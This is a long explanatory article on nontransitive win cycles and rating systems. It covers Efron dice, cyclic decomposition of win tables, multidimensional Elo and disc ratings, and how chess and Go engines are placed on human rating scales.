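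Their short note did not mention dice, according to *Intransitive Dice* (2013), but dice became the standard illustration after Martin Gardner wrote about them in 1970. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives a set of three-sided dice, with 1, 5 and 9 on die A, 3, 4 and 8 on die B, and 2, 6 and 7 on die C.

When die A is rolled against die B, the 9 beats all three of B's numbers, the 5 beats two of them and the 1 beats none, so A wins 5 of the 9 combinations. B beats C in 5 of 9 combinations, and C beats A in 5 of 9. All three dice average 5. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of $\mathbb{Z}^d$* (2026) contains a geometric example, where the scores are counts of black cubes in randomly shifted windows. The three scores also have equal averages, and each beats the next in the cycle between 50.4% and 51.6% of the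 time.

Cycles can be stronger than this. The statistician Bradley Efron designed four six-sided dice in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3.

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 |

A beats B whenever A rolls a 4, and B beats C whenever C rolls a 2. C beats D if C rolls a 6 (one time in three), or if C rolls a 2 and D rolls a 1 (also one time in three). D beats A if D rolls a 5 (half the time), or if D rolls a 1 and A rolls a 0 (one time in six). Someone who had seen only the first three pairings would multiply odds of 2 to 1 three times and give A an 89% chance against D, but A's actual chance is 33%.

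*Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) derives the highest probability with which every agent in such a cycle can beat the next. This limit is about 0.618 for three agents, 2/3 for four and 0.732 for ten, and it approaches 3/4 as the cycle gets longer. Efron's dice reach the limit for four, so no set of four can do better. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand give the formula for n agents as 1 − 1/(4cos²(π/(n+2))).

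Three loaded dice reach the limit of 0.618. A always scores 2, B scores 1 with probability p and otherwise 4, and C scores 3 with probability p and otherwise 0. A beats B and C beats A, each with probability p. B loses to C only when B scores 1 and C scores 3, so B beats C with probability 1 − p². Raising p increases the first two probabilities and lowers the third. All three are equal when p² + p = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.618. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) cites a result that ordinary fair dice can produce any rational value between 1/2 and that limit.

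If performances are independent, three agents cannot each beat the next 65% of the time in a cycle, and no cycle of any length can have every link at 75% or more. A condition that Trybuła proved also gives a bound for links of unequal strength. If A beats B and B beats C, each more than 61.8% of the time, A's chance of beating C is at least the product of those two probabilities. Two links of 75% give a bound of 56.25%, which lies between the answers from the weak and strong conditions. Two links of 99% give 98%, so lopsided results carry over well even without strong stochastic transitivity.

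The limits apply only to the least lopsided pairing in a cycle, so another pairing can be very lopsided. Suppose A is consistent and beats B 98% of the time, losing only when B has a freak performance that nobody can match. C takes a gamble that succeeds 50.5% of the time. When it succeeds, C outscores everything except B's freak performance, and when it fails, C scores nothing. C is then a slight favourite against A. B is a slight favourite against C, because B wins whenever C's gamble fails and occasionally when it succeeds. A therefore beats B 98% of the time but is not the favourite against C, who is almost level with B.

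Stronger cycles are possible when the performances are not independent. Imagine a video game with three equally common maps. From best to worst, the agents rank A, B, C on the first map, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two of the three maps, as B does C and C does A. Usiskin shows that, in such cases, each of n agents can beat the next with a probability of at most (n − 1)/n, which is 2/3 for three agents and 99% for a hundred.

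Even that limit assumes that each agent has a single score that is used against every opponent. Rock-paper-scissors players who never change their move can form a cycle in which each player beats the next 100% of the time. In games like chess and Go, a player's moves depend on the opponent's, so neither the 0.618 limit nor the 3/4 limit can rule out a strong cycle.

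## Testing how transitive a game is

Few games are perfectly additive or purely cyclic like rock-paper-scissors. A table of win rates helps to place a game between these extremes, because any such table splits into a part that ratings explain and a cyclic part.

If A and C play for the first time, A might win only 60% of the games instead of the 90% that additivity predicted from the two 75% links. The first step in splitting this table is to convert the three results to log-odds. Each agent's rating is then its average log-odds against everyone in the table, counting 0 for itself. A's rating is (0 + 1.10 + 0.41) / 3, or 0.50, B's is 0 and C's is −0.50. The last step is to subtract the rating gaps from the log-odds.

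| Pairing | Log-odds | Rating gap | Left over (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B against C | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C against A | −0.41 | −1.00 | 0.60 |

The cyclic part of the table is the amount left over after fitting the ratings, which is the same on every link of the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The ratings alone predict win rates of 62%, 62% and 73%.

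The table has a cyclic part but no cycle, because A is still the favourite against C. If we measure each part by the sum of its squared entries, the cyclic part makes up 42% of the total. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, use the fact that three agents cannot form a cycle if this share is a third or less. With a larger share, a cycle is possible but not certain.

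Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that ratings reproduce a table exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of three agents. Here they add up to 1.79. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) explain the condition in terms of betting in *The Network HHD*. If each pair plays once, the sequence "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" should be exactly as likely as the reverse. In this table it is six times as likely.

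The method also works when some pairings are missing, by choosing the ratings that minimize the squared leftovers. But it can detect a cyclic part only if the pairings form loops. If ten agents are paired in a chain, there are nine pairings and no loops, so ratings fit the results perfectly whatever the game is like. If all 45 pairings take place, there are 36 independent loops, each a separate test. Strang and colleagues prove that, on average, tournaments with more possible pairings are more cyclic, so a good fit to a sparse table is weak evidence of additivity.

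Noise causes the opposite error. If three equally good agents play one game per pair, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten such agents make 120 groups of three, so about 30 would form cycles by luck alone. Strang and colleagues say that filling the gaps in a table with random results also exaggerates the cyclic part.

### Ratings with more than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues tried to predict the cyclic part as well as measure it. Their *multidimensional Elo* gives each agent an ordinary rating r and, in the simplest version, two more numbers, x and y:

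log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B)

The last two terms change sign when A and B swap places, as log-odds must, and they can favour each agent over the next around a loop. If we draw each agent's x and y as an arrow, three arrows of length 0.83, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the leftover 0.60 on every link in the example. More complicated patterns need more pairs of numbers for each agent.

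Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one that used a "value network", which judges positions, and one that used a "policy network", which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
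| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value version beats Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

An indirect comparison that multiplied odds would have made the value version almost certain to beat Zen, because it usually beat the policy version, which beat Zen every time. Yet the value version lost 60% of its games against Zen. Independent performances cannot explain this either, because they would give the value version at least a 70% chance of beating Zen, the product of the other two win rates. Unless small samples made the win rates badly wrong, the programs' styles must have mattered.

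Across all eight programs, the typical error fell from about 11 percentage points with Elo to about 5. However, this error was measured on the same results used to fit the model, which had 24 parameters for 28 pairings.

Predicting new results is harder. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) notes that the method routinely does worse than ordinary Elo in practice, and suspects that people have been using it incorrectly. Its main warnings are:

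- **Updates can feed on themselves.** The size of each update depends on the size of the current numbers, so they can explode or shrink to nothing. In one simulation, a player who truly won 60% of games ended up with a predicted 50%. Scaling each update by the length of the two players' arrows prevents this.
- **Agents must start with different numbers.** If everyone starts with the same arrow, the fit gets stuck. Random starting values solve the problem.
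- **The arrows have no meaning by themselves.** Two analysts can get different arrows from the same games, so they should compare the predicted probabilities instead.
- **The data may not determine the answer.** Additional games between the same pairs don't always help.

The last warning matters most for agents who have never met. The guide considers four players, where A has played B and C, who have both played D. Suppose A beats B and C 75% of the time each, and B and C each beat D 75% of the time. Ordinary Elo predicts that A beats D 90% of the time, whether it compares them through B or through C. But if B and C are evenly matched, the arrows can fit all four results perfectly while giving A any chance against D from almost 0% to almost 100%. Allowing for style makes the model more realistic, but it can also leave no basis for predicting how A would do against D.

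### Strength and consistency

The disc rating of Bertrand and colleagues uses two numbers per agent instead of three. It drops the separate rating and keeps only the part with the arrows, here written with u and v:

log-odds that A beats B = u(A)v(B) − v(A)u(B)

Such a game is either free of cycles or has a single cycle running through every player, apart from borderline cases. If it has no cycles, one can choose the numbers so that every v is positive, and the formula becomes

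log-odds that A beats B = v(A) × v(B) × (strength of A − strength of B)

where strength is u divided by v. Bertrand and colleagues call v an agent's *consistency*. A consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones.

This solves the earlier puzzle, in which player 1 beat both opponents 55% of the time and player 2 beat player 3 95% of the time, but Elo wrongly ranked player 2 first. Giving players 1, 2 and 3 strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduces all three win rates, with player 1 the strongest but very inconsistent.

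Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in each table and predicted them from the rest. In an artificial, purely cyclic game, Elo's typical error was 28 percentage points and the disc rating's was close to zero. In an equal mixture of an Elo game and a cyclic one, both had typical errors of about 18 or 19 points. Adding a second pair of numbers per agent reduced the disc rating's error to 5 points.

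Bertrand and colleagues also used tables from real and theoretical games played by programs. On average, the disc rating predicted better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and its advantage was greatest in strongly cyclic games such as a simplified form of poker. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, giving each player extra numbers did not improve the predictions, and they could not explain why.

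Neither method detects cycles reliably. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2024) prove that both can misrepresent who beats whom in a game with no cycles. In rare cases the disc method splits such a game into parts that are all cyclic. Vadori and Savani instead shrink the large winning margins until all margins are nearly equal, fit Elo ratings, and then reverse the shrinking. The ratings then depend mostly on how many opponents each agent beats, which gives the right order when there are no cycles. This guarantee requires a complete table, so it doesn't cover predicting the result of a missing pairing.

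### Are there fewer cycles near the top?

Claims of dominance usually concern very strong agents, so it matters whether cycles become rarer as skill increases. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that they do. They picture a game as a shape whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. In this picture, games that people enjoy are narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow at the top.

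They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Their proof uses players who announce an identity number through their opening moves. Each player then looks up, in a table agreed in advance, which of the two is supposed to win, and plays accordingly. The table can contain any cycle. Noughts and crosses has room for 47 such players, and Go has room for a cycle of at least 2^1000 players. But these players lose on purpose whenever the table requires it, so the proof is weak evidence about agents who are trying to win.

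Evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments in which Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents for each of several games. They used two standard search methods, varied how far the agents searched and their random choices, and built some agents to lose. After working out the result of every pairing, they looked for a mixture of agents that no single agent could beat on average. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture contains only that agent, while in rock-paper-scissors it contains all three. They removed the agents in the mixture as a group, then repeated the process on the rest. Large groups indicate many cycles, and in the real games the largest groups were at middling skill.

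Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the best mixture of agents from a higher group at least breaks even, on average, against the best mixture from a lower one. But they say that in real games, not every agent in the higher group beats every agent in the lower one. An individual from the lower group can even beat one from the higher group, so indirect comparisons across groups can be wrong.

The sample of agents also limits the conclusion. The Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and its strongest agents were variations on the same search methods. The agents for the video game StarCraft II came from training a single system, AlphaStar. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) re-examined the AlphaStar data and found a strong correlation between an agent's strength and the number of cyclic relations, unlike in games such as Hex. In full-sized Go, researchers later found weak programs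 that beat superhuman ones, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow top.

### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over a billion games from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games for each month. They divided players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as a single player, and averaged the results between each pair of bands over both colours. They used the score that Elo predicts when two bands had never met with a given colour assignment.

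They then counted the cycles of three passing through each band and grouped the bands by Czarnecki's method.

| Rating on the website | Cycles and group sizes |
|---|---|
| Below 1300 | Fewer and smaller as ratings fall |
| 1300 to 1700 | Highest, in every year studied |
| Above 1700 | Fewer and smaller as ratings rise |

Most players are also rated between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they face so many styles that could counter their own.

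The method could produce part of this pattern by itself. Gaps are filled with Elo predictions, which contain no cycles, and these gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players. Neighbouring bands are also so close in strength that luck can reverse the result. If two bands are 10 points apart, the stronger should score 51.4%, and the standard error is still as large as that advantage after about 1,200 games. A cycle among bands also differs from a cycle among individuals, because each band averages thousands of styles.

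Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found a similar bulge at middling ratings in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, though that is a small number to spread over a whole table of rating bands. They also found cycles among successive saved versions of a program that learned by playing itself, so it is risky to infer that a version would beat much earlier ones because each version beat the one before it.

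Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, their method found no cycles. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result supports placing strong human players in a single ranking. But it may not extend to non-human players or to players far apart in strength, since people who play each other that often are probably close in strength.

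### Why similar agents form orderly rankings

Even in a game with a large cyclic part, similar agents will tend to form a neat hierarchy. Cebra and Strang prove this under three main assumptions:

1. Numbers such as reaction speed or willingness to take risks describe each agent, and the advantage of one agent over another changes smoothly with those numbers.
2. The agents are concentrated around one typical agent.
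3. Some small change to the typical agent would give it an advantage over its unchanged self.

Within a small patch of the space of possible agents, one agent's advantage over another is almost exactly the difference between their ratings, just as a small patch of a curved hillside is almost a flat slope. Halving the variation among the agents halves the rating part of their log-odds but reduces the cyclic part to a quarter. As the variation shrinks towards zero, the probability that the group contains no cycles approaches 1.

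The third assumption can fail if a population has evolved to a point where no small change helps. The flat slope then disappears, and cycles can survive among agents that differ in several traits.

This result weakens a common kind of evidence for transitivity, because we should expect orderly rankings among a program's versions, or among human players, whether or not the wider game is transitive. Suppose the cyclic part accounts for 1% of the squared log-odds within a group. In a group ten times as varied, the rating part would be 100 times as large and the cyclic part 10,000 times as large, so each would account for about half. The approximation may not hold over such a distance, but we cannot learn that from the ranking within the small group either.

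This doesn't make the underdog likely to win, because the cyclic part could favour either side, and a large rating gap can outweigh a moderate cyclic part. Adjusting the log-odds by 0.60, as in the first example, would change Stockfish's odds against Carlsen from about 110 to 1 to either about 60 to 1 or about 200 to 1, depending on which side it favoured. The discrepancy for the Go programs was much larger, enough to make a near-certain winner the underdog.

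### A short test procedure

1. Draw a network with a line between every two agents that have played. If a single chain connects A to C, the record contains no test of additivity.
2. Play pairings that close loops between *different kinds* of agents first. If A is a machine and C is human, more games between machines add little. A weakened version of A against C, or A against a stronger human, is more useful, especially if the match is close enough for both sides to win games.
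3. Choose which loops to test before seeing the results, because a search through many loops will find cycles that are only luck.
4. Hide each known pairing between the two kinds of agent in turn, predict it from the others, and record the error in log-odds. The spread of these errors is a better margin for A against C than the one a rating system reports.

The number of games needed to detect a cycle depends on how strong the cycle is. The table assumes three agents that each beat the next with the same probability, independent games without draws, and an 80% chance of detecting the cycle at the 5% significance level.

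| Each beats the next | Games per pairing to show that log-odds don't add up | Games per pairing to show that all three are favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 1,600 | about 6,000 |
| 55% | about 260 | about 960 |
| 60% | about 70 | about 240 |
| 75% | about 12 | about 34 |

Showing a cycle takes several times as many games because each of the three results must be convincing on its own. Strong cycles can be found with few games, so it is worth playing even a few dozen between agents of different kinds.

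No number of other games can test the pairing of A and C. A could lose to C even if the ratings fit every other result perfectly, because every loop that would reveal the problem includes the missing pairing. The errors from step 4 are a guide only if A against C resembles the hidden pairings. If no agent of A's kind has ever played one of C's kind, there are no similar pairings to hide, so the record can't be used to estimate how large the error could be.

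## Placing machines on a human scale

Chess engines have rarely played people, and most of those games were long ago. Each group usually plays its own members, so each has its own ratings. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines, but it would greatly change predictions about their games against people.

Joining the human and engine rating lists requires anchors, which are agents with results against both humans and engines. The anchors determine two numbers. The *shift* is the number of points to add to an engine's rating to put it on the human list. The *stretch* is the number of human points that correspond to 100 engine points. One anchor can determine the shift at its own level of strength, but determining the stretch requires anchors at several levels.

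### How chess lists got their human level

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess computers since 1984. SSDF explained in about 1995 that its members had played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and used the results to set the level of its rating list. The list used the Swedish rating scale, and American ratings were about 150 points higher.

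SSDF then lowered its ratings seven times between 1985 and 2000, by about 280 points in total, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The last and largest reduction took off 100 points because the top programs looked too strong compared with people. A badly chosen starting level could explain the early reductions, but the same pattern would appear if engines' gains against older engines overstated their gains against people.

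The wiki records no correction after 2000. SSDF had already noted that stronger programs made it harder to arrange meaningful games against people. The top ratings kept rising, and in May 2023 the engine Lc0 became the first to pass 3600, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). Its rating of 3610 was 728 points above the human record, so its position depends on long chains of games between engines.

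The Computer Chess Rating Lists have no human players at all. Their blitz list of May 2026 covers 1.96 million games among 2,782 programs, according to CCRL (2026). People who want a human equivalent have to link the list to old matches. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, asked on a forum in 2020 how well this list and a rival one, CEGT, matched human ratings. The replies to Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, cite these results:

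| Year | Program | Opponents | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Rebel Century | Loek van Wely | 2 out of 4 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Garry Kasparov | 2 out of 4 |
| 2004 | Fritz 8 | Three grandmasters in Bilbao | 3.5 out of 4 |
| 2005 | Fritz 9 | Three grandmasters in Bilbao | 2 out of 4 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz 10 | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 6 |

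The Fritz programs scored 15.5 points in 26 games. Even if one program had played all 26 games and about half had been draws, the results would determine its rating only to within roughly 100 points either way. In fact, the versions, hardware and opponents all varied.

The two lists also disagree about these programs, though they roughly agree on the strongest engines of 2020, at around 3500. Deep Fritz 10, for example, is rated 2830 on CCRL and 2659 on CEGT. Kaufman attributes the difference to the software that calculates the ratings. Rebel Century drew a short match with van Wely when he was rated 2714, yet it is rated only 2543 on CCRL and 2379 on CEGT. Judging by that one match, both lists underrate old engines.

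In an earlier thread, *CCRL scaling versus human player*, Picado and Kaufman (2019) discuss how to convert engine ratings to a human scale. Kaufman thinks an engine rated 2700 on CCRL would earn a rating above 2800 against people. One of his reasons is that the program Junior 5 performed at a 2700 level over nine games against top players in 1998, on much slower hardware. But he also thinks rating gaps between engines are too wide by human standards, and would shrink them to about 85% of their size on CCRL's slower list and 70% on CEGT.

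In the same thread, Laskos (2019) treats 2800 as the point where the engine and human scales meet and shrinks distances from it to 70%. *A direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* contains an equivalent rule: human rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840. This converts an engine rating of 3700 to 3430, which would cut the engine's odds against Carlsen from about 110 to 1 to about 23 to 1. Shrinking distances to 85% instead would give about 51 to 1. The forum member who uses the 0.70 rule warns against extrapolating beyond the data, and 3700 is far above the ratings in the old matches.

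The playing strength that a given human rating represents has also changed. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million slow games from 2015 to 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. Stronger players draw more often, and by this measure a player rated 2000 after the pandemic resembled a player rated 2144 before it, probably because everyone had started to learn from better engines. Ratings don't rise when all players improve together, so an engine that earned 2700 against the players of 1998 might earn less today. But the change was smaller at higher ratings and may be slight among the best players.

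### Newer games between engines and people

In April 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang played 44 games against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself. He scored 4 points, as Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports.

| Time for each player | Games | Tang's points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2 | 0 |
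| 5 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 8 | 1.5 |
| Tang's choice, mostly 15 seconds | 30 | 2.5 |

A score of 40 to 4 is odds of 10 to 1, or a rating gap of exactly 400 points. That figure mainly describes very fast chess. Tang's only win came after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move and lost its queen. Lichess estimates that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the blunder. All three draws in the one-minute games were fortresses, positions in which the stronger side cannot break through. Leela won all six games at the slower time limits, but those games alone show only that its win probability was at least 54%.

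The match confirms that Leela was far stronger than one grandmaster at fast chess, but it is weak evidence of how much stronger today's engines are. Kaufman reports that Nakamura scored about 1 point in 20 against the full-strength Komodo on Chess.com, at five minutes plus two seconds a move. He estimated a human blitz rating of about 3400 from that score. One win in 20 games is compatible with any rating gap from about 190 to 1,160 points.

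A program's rating on Lichess can depend heavily on whether it plays people or other programs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a program that chooses moves without searching ahead. Its blitz rating was 2895 when it played only people and 2299 when it played only programs. If two players on the same scale were 596 points apart, the higher-rated one would be a 31-to-1 favourite, but here the same program earned both ratings.

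The gap is large enough to reverse a comparison. The program learned from a version of Stockfish rated 2713 against other programs. Comparing that rating with the program's rating in the human pool would make the program seem 182 points stronger than Stockfish, but within the pool of programs it was 414 points weaker.

Direct games are easy to collect when a program is about as strong as its opponents. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) collected 7,483 blitz games between chess programs and 2,412 people over several weeks. Many AI papers take the easier route of testing a new program against Stockfish's weaker settings. The two lowest have ratings of about 1320 and 1468, but *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that these ratings come from games between copies of Stockfish and depend on the hardware, version and time limit. Beating the 1468 setting therefore doesn't show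 that a program would beat a person rated 1468.

### One Go program with three ratings

Go offers an unusually clear example of how much the anchor matters. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) wanted to know the strength of a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, that took 800 search steps before each move. The copy had never played a human or KataGo, the program they studied, and DeepMind had not released it.

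It did have an indirect connection to two open-source programs, GnuGo and Pachi, which had ranks on a Go server where people play. The first calculation goes as follows:

1. With about 10,000 search steps, Pachi has a rank of 2-dan, a strong amateur level. Wang and colleagues take this to mean 2200 on the European Go Federation's scale.
2. AlphaZero is 1,868 Elo points stronger than this Pachi, which means odds of about 47,000 to 1.
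3. The European scale uses a different formula. A player rated G has odds of ((3300 − H) / (3300 − G))^7 against a player rated H. Odds of 47,000 to 1 against a player on 2200 require a rating of 3063.
4. Ilya Shikshin, then the top European professional, had 2830 on this scale and 2979 on a world list that uses Elo points. AlphaZero's 3063 gives it odds of about 120 to 1 against him, or 834 Elo points, which puts it at 3813 on the world list.

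The best human on that list was rated 3845, so AlphaZero would be almost his equal. Wang and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a stronger version of Pachi and with GnuGo.

| Anchor | Assumed European rating | AlphaZero's lead over the anchor | AlphaZero's world rating | Chance against the top human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 steps | 2200 | 1,868 | 3813 | 45% |
| Pachi, 100,000 steps | 2400 | 1,230 | 3419 | 8% |
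| GnuGo | 1050 | 2,099 | 3174 | 2% |

AlphaZero's highest and lowest ratings differ because human ranks and games among programs give different gaps between GnuGo and the smaller Pachi. The smaller Pachi is about 870 Elo points above GnuGo according to the assumed ranks, but only 231 points above it according to games among programs. The 639-point difference between these gaps equals the difference between AlphaZero's highest and lowest ratings.

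Stretching the scale by a different amount would not fix this, because the two versions of Pachi disagree in the other direction. The gap between them is about 244 points according to the assumed ranks and 638 according to the programs' games. Shrinking every gap between programs would improve the match for Pachi but worsen it for the earlier comparison.

Wang and colleagues distrust the first estimate because its gap of 1,868 points is large. The second uses a smaller gap, but nobody had published a rank for Pachi at 100,000 steps, so they used 4-dan (2400), their guess at its maximum. If the real rank was lower, AlphaZero's rating falls below 3419. GnuGo's rank is better documented, but its gap is the largest.

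They therefore tried a fourth method, using the professional Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss to an earlier program, AlphaGo, in 2016. On a scale where GnuGo is rated 0, a stronger setting of AlphaZero is rated 3139. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 games out of 100, which puts that program 70 points lower, at 3069. The AlphaGo that played Lee was another 761 points lower, at 2308. A 4–1 score implies a gap of 240 points, which puts Lee at 2068. The copy of AlphaZero in question is rated 2099, which would give it a 54% chance of beating him.

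Only five games on this route involve a human, and a 4–1 result is compatible with anything from Lee being 160 points stronger than AlphaGo to his being about 920 points weaker. The thinking times also differ, since Lee had two hours plus extra time, while the calculation treats AlphaGo as having one second per move. Wang and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero at this setting was somewhere between the world's top 300 and slightly superhuman. This range is a fair summary of the evidence, but it is too wide to say who would be the favourite.

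### The chain behind KataGo's rating

The same paper estimates the strength of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The comparison with humans relies on results from ELF OpenGo, an older program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

| Step | Evidence | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human | World rating list | | 3845 |
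| ELF prototype, 80,000 search steps | Unbeaten in 20 games; assumed to win at least 90% against the top human | +400 | 4245 |
| Final version of ELF | Comparison with the prototype | +150 | 4395 |
| Original KataGo, 80,000 steps | Slightly stronger than ELF at 1,600 steps; assumed level at 80,000 | 0 | 4395 |
| Original KataGo, 1,600 steps | Extrapolation from a graph of rating against search | −834 | 3561 |
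| Newer KataGo, no search | 27 wins in 3,200 games against the previous program | −823 | 2738 |
| Newer KataGo, 8 steps | Games between programs | +325 | 3063 |
| Newer KataGo, 512 steps | Games between programs | +1,437 | 4500 |

Only one link in this chain involves people. Its 90% win rate is an assumption, because 20 straight wins support a lower bound of only 83%, and the opponents were not all the best in the world. Using 83% would lower every later rating by about 120 points. Even if ELF had only been level with the top human, KataGo with 512 steps would be rated 4100 and would still be an 81% favourite. Because ELF never lost, the real ratings could also be higher.

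The other links assume that rating gaps can be added. But the chain goes down 1,657 points and then up 1,762, so some errors cancel. Suppose gaps between programs should shrink to 70% of their size, as Laskos suggests for chess. The rating of KataGo with 512 steps would then fall from 4500 to about 4420. The rating of KataGo without search would change more, from 2738 to about 3190, because it depends only on the downward links.

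The evidence that KataGo with search is superhuman in ordinary games is therefore much better than the evidence for the exact strength of its no-search version. Wang and colleagues checked the no-search version's strength using rankings from an online server, where slightly older no-search versions ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among people who ranked between 6th and 78th in Europe. They warn that people play less seriously online, that some cheat with programs, and that people can play the same program repeatedly until they find what works against it. The last problem is serious even for KataGo with search, which lost to opponents trained specifically to beat it.

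### Do the odds hold at 800 points?

A rating equals the log-odds of real results only if the Elo curve fits those results. There is little data to check this for wide gaps. SSDF regarded matches between programs more than 400 points apart as meaningless, and CCRL tells its testers to avoid them. This is sensible for rating engines, but larger gaps on these lists therefore come almost entirely from adding smaller ones.

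Human results fit the curve reasonably well when players are close. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) reports that players rated 100 points higher than their opponents won 70% of the games that had a winner. If about 30% of games were draws, that gives a score of 64%, as the formula predicts. The database also contains three huge upsets:

| Rating gap | Expected score of the weaker player |
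|---|---|
| 776 | 1 in 88 |
| 877 | 1 in 157 |
| 1,022 | 1 in 360 |

These upsets don't prove the formula wrong, because some should occur if players that far apart meet often enough. A proper test would count all the games at each gap.

Favourites generally do worse than predicted when rating gaps are large, according to Kominek in De Billoëz's thread. He suspects that strong people often accept an easy draw, while engines play on. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) found that the standard curve doesn't fit Lichess games either, where the relation between rating gap and score changes with the players' level and the time limit. The winner of a 2010 contest to predict chess results used ratings closer together than Elo's (*How I won the "Chess Ratings - Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition*, 2010). Together, these findings suggest that the usual odds are too lopsided for people far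 apart in strength, but none of these sources measures the error at 800 points or between a person and a machine.

Uncertainty about the ratings would have the same effect even if the curve were perfect. At a gap of 800 points, the underdog should score 1 point in 101 games. If the true gap is equally likely to be 600 or 1,000 points, the underdog should average about 1 point in 59 games, because a 600-point gap raises the expected score by much more than a 1,000-point gap lowers it.

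For even larger gaps, the weaker player's predicted chance of winning depends heavily on the choice of curve. At a gap of 2,400 points, it is one in a million under Bradley-Terry but about 1 in 90 quadrillion under the normal curve. Confirming by direct play that the chance is as low as one in a million would take about 3.7 million straight wins by the stronger player, nearly twice the number of games on the CCRL blitz list.

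Long before that point, accidents become more likely than an upset on merit. During his match against Leela, Tang once moved his king to the wrong square by a slip of the mouse. When the organisers let him take the move back, the software connecting Leela to the website crashed, and Leela lost about 15 seconds. Neither accident changed a result. But if a crash or illness makes the favourite lose one game in 1,000, the underdog's chance can't be much below 0.1%, however large the gap in skill. That chance corresponds to a rating gap of 1,200 points. A forecaster who calculates a one-in-a-million chance of an upset should estimate how often such accidents happen and use that rate as a minimum.

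### Draws and perfect play

A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn position into a loss, but it can't force a win from a drawn position against an opponent who makes no mistakes. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, then there is a limit to how far any opponent can outrate a player who can sometimes hold a draw.

| Share of games the weaker side draws | Its score, if it loses the rest | Largest possible gap |
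|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 10% | 5% | 511 |
| 2% | 1% | 798 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 920 |

If Carlsen could draw one game in 50 against any opponent, no engine could be more than 798 rating points above him. The limit depends on how the games start. Kominek compared ten top engines with twelve rated about 160 points lower on his full list, in games from 324 different starting arrangements of the pieces. From the arrangement that separated the two groups best, the gap was 245 points and 52% of games were draws. From the arrangement that separated them worst, the gap was 84 points and 80% were draws. The normal starting position was the third worst at separating them.

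Wolfgang and Banks (2024) point out in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* that high draw rates have compressed ratings at the top of the engine lists in the same way. In De Billoëz's thread, Peter Berger writes that Crafty, an old and far weaker engine, always gets a draw within about ten games in his tests against the newest engines. One draw and nine losses would mean a gap of about 510 points.

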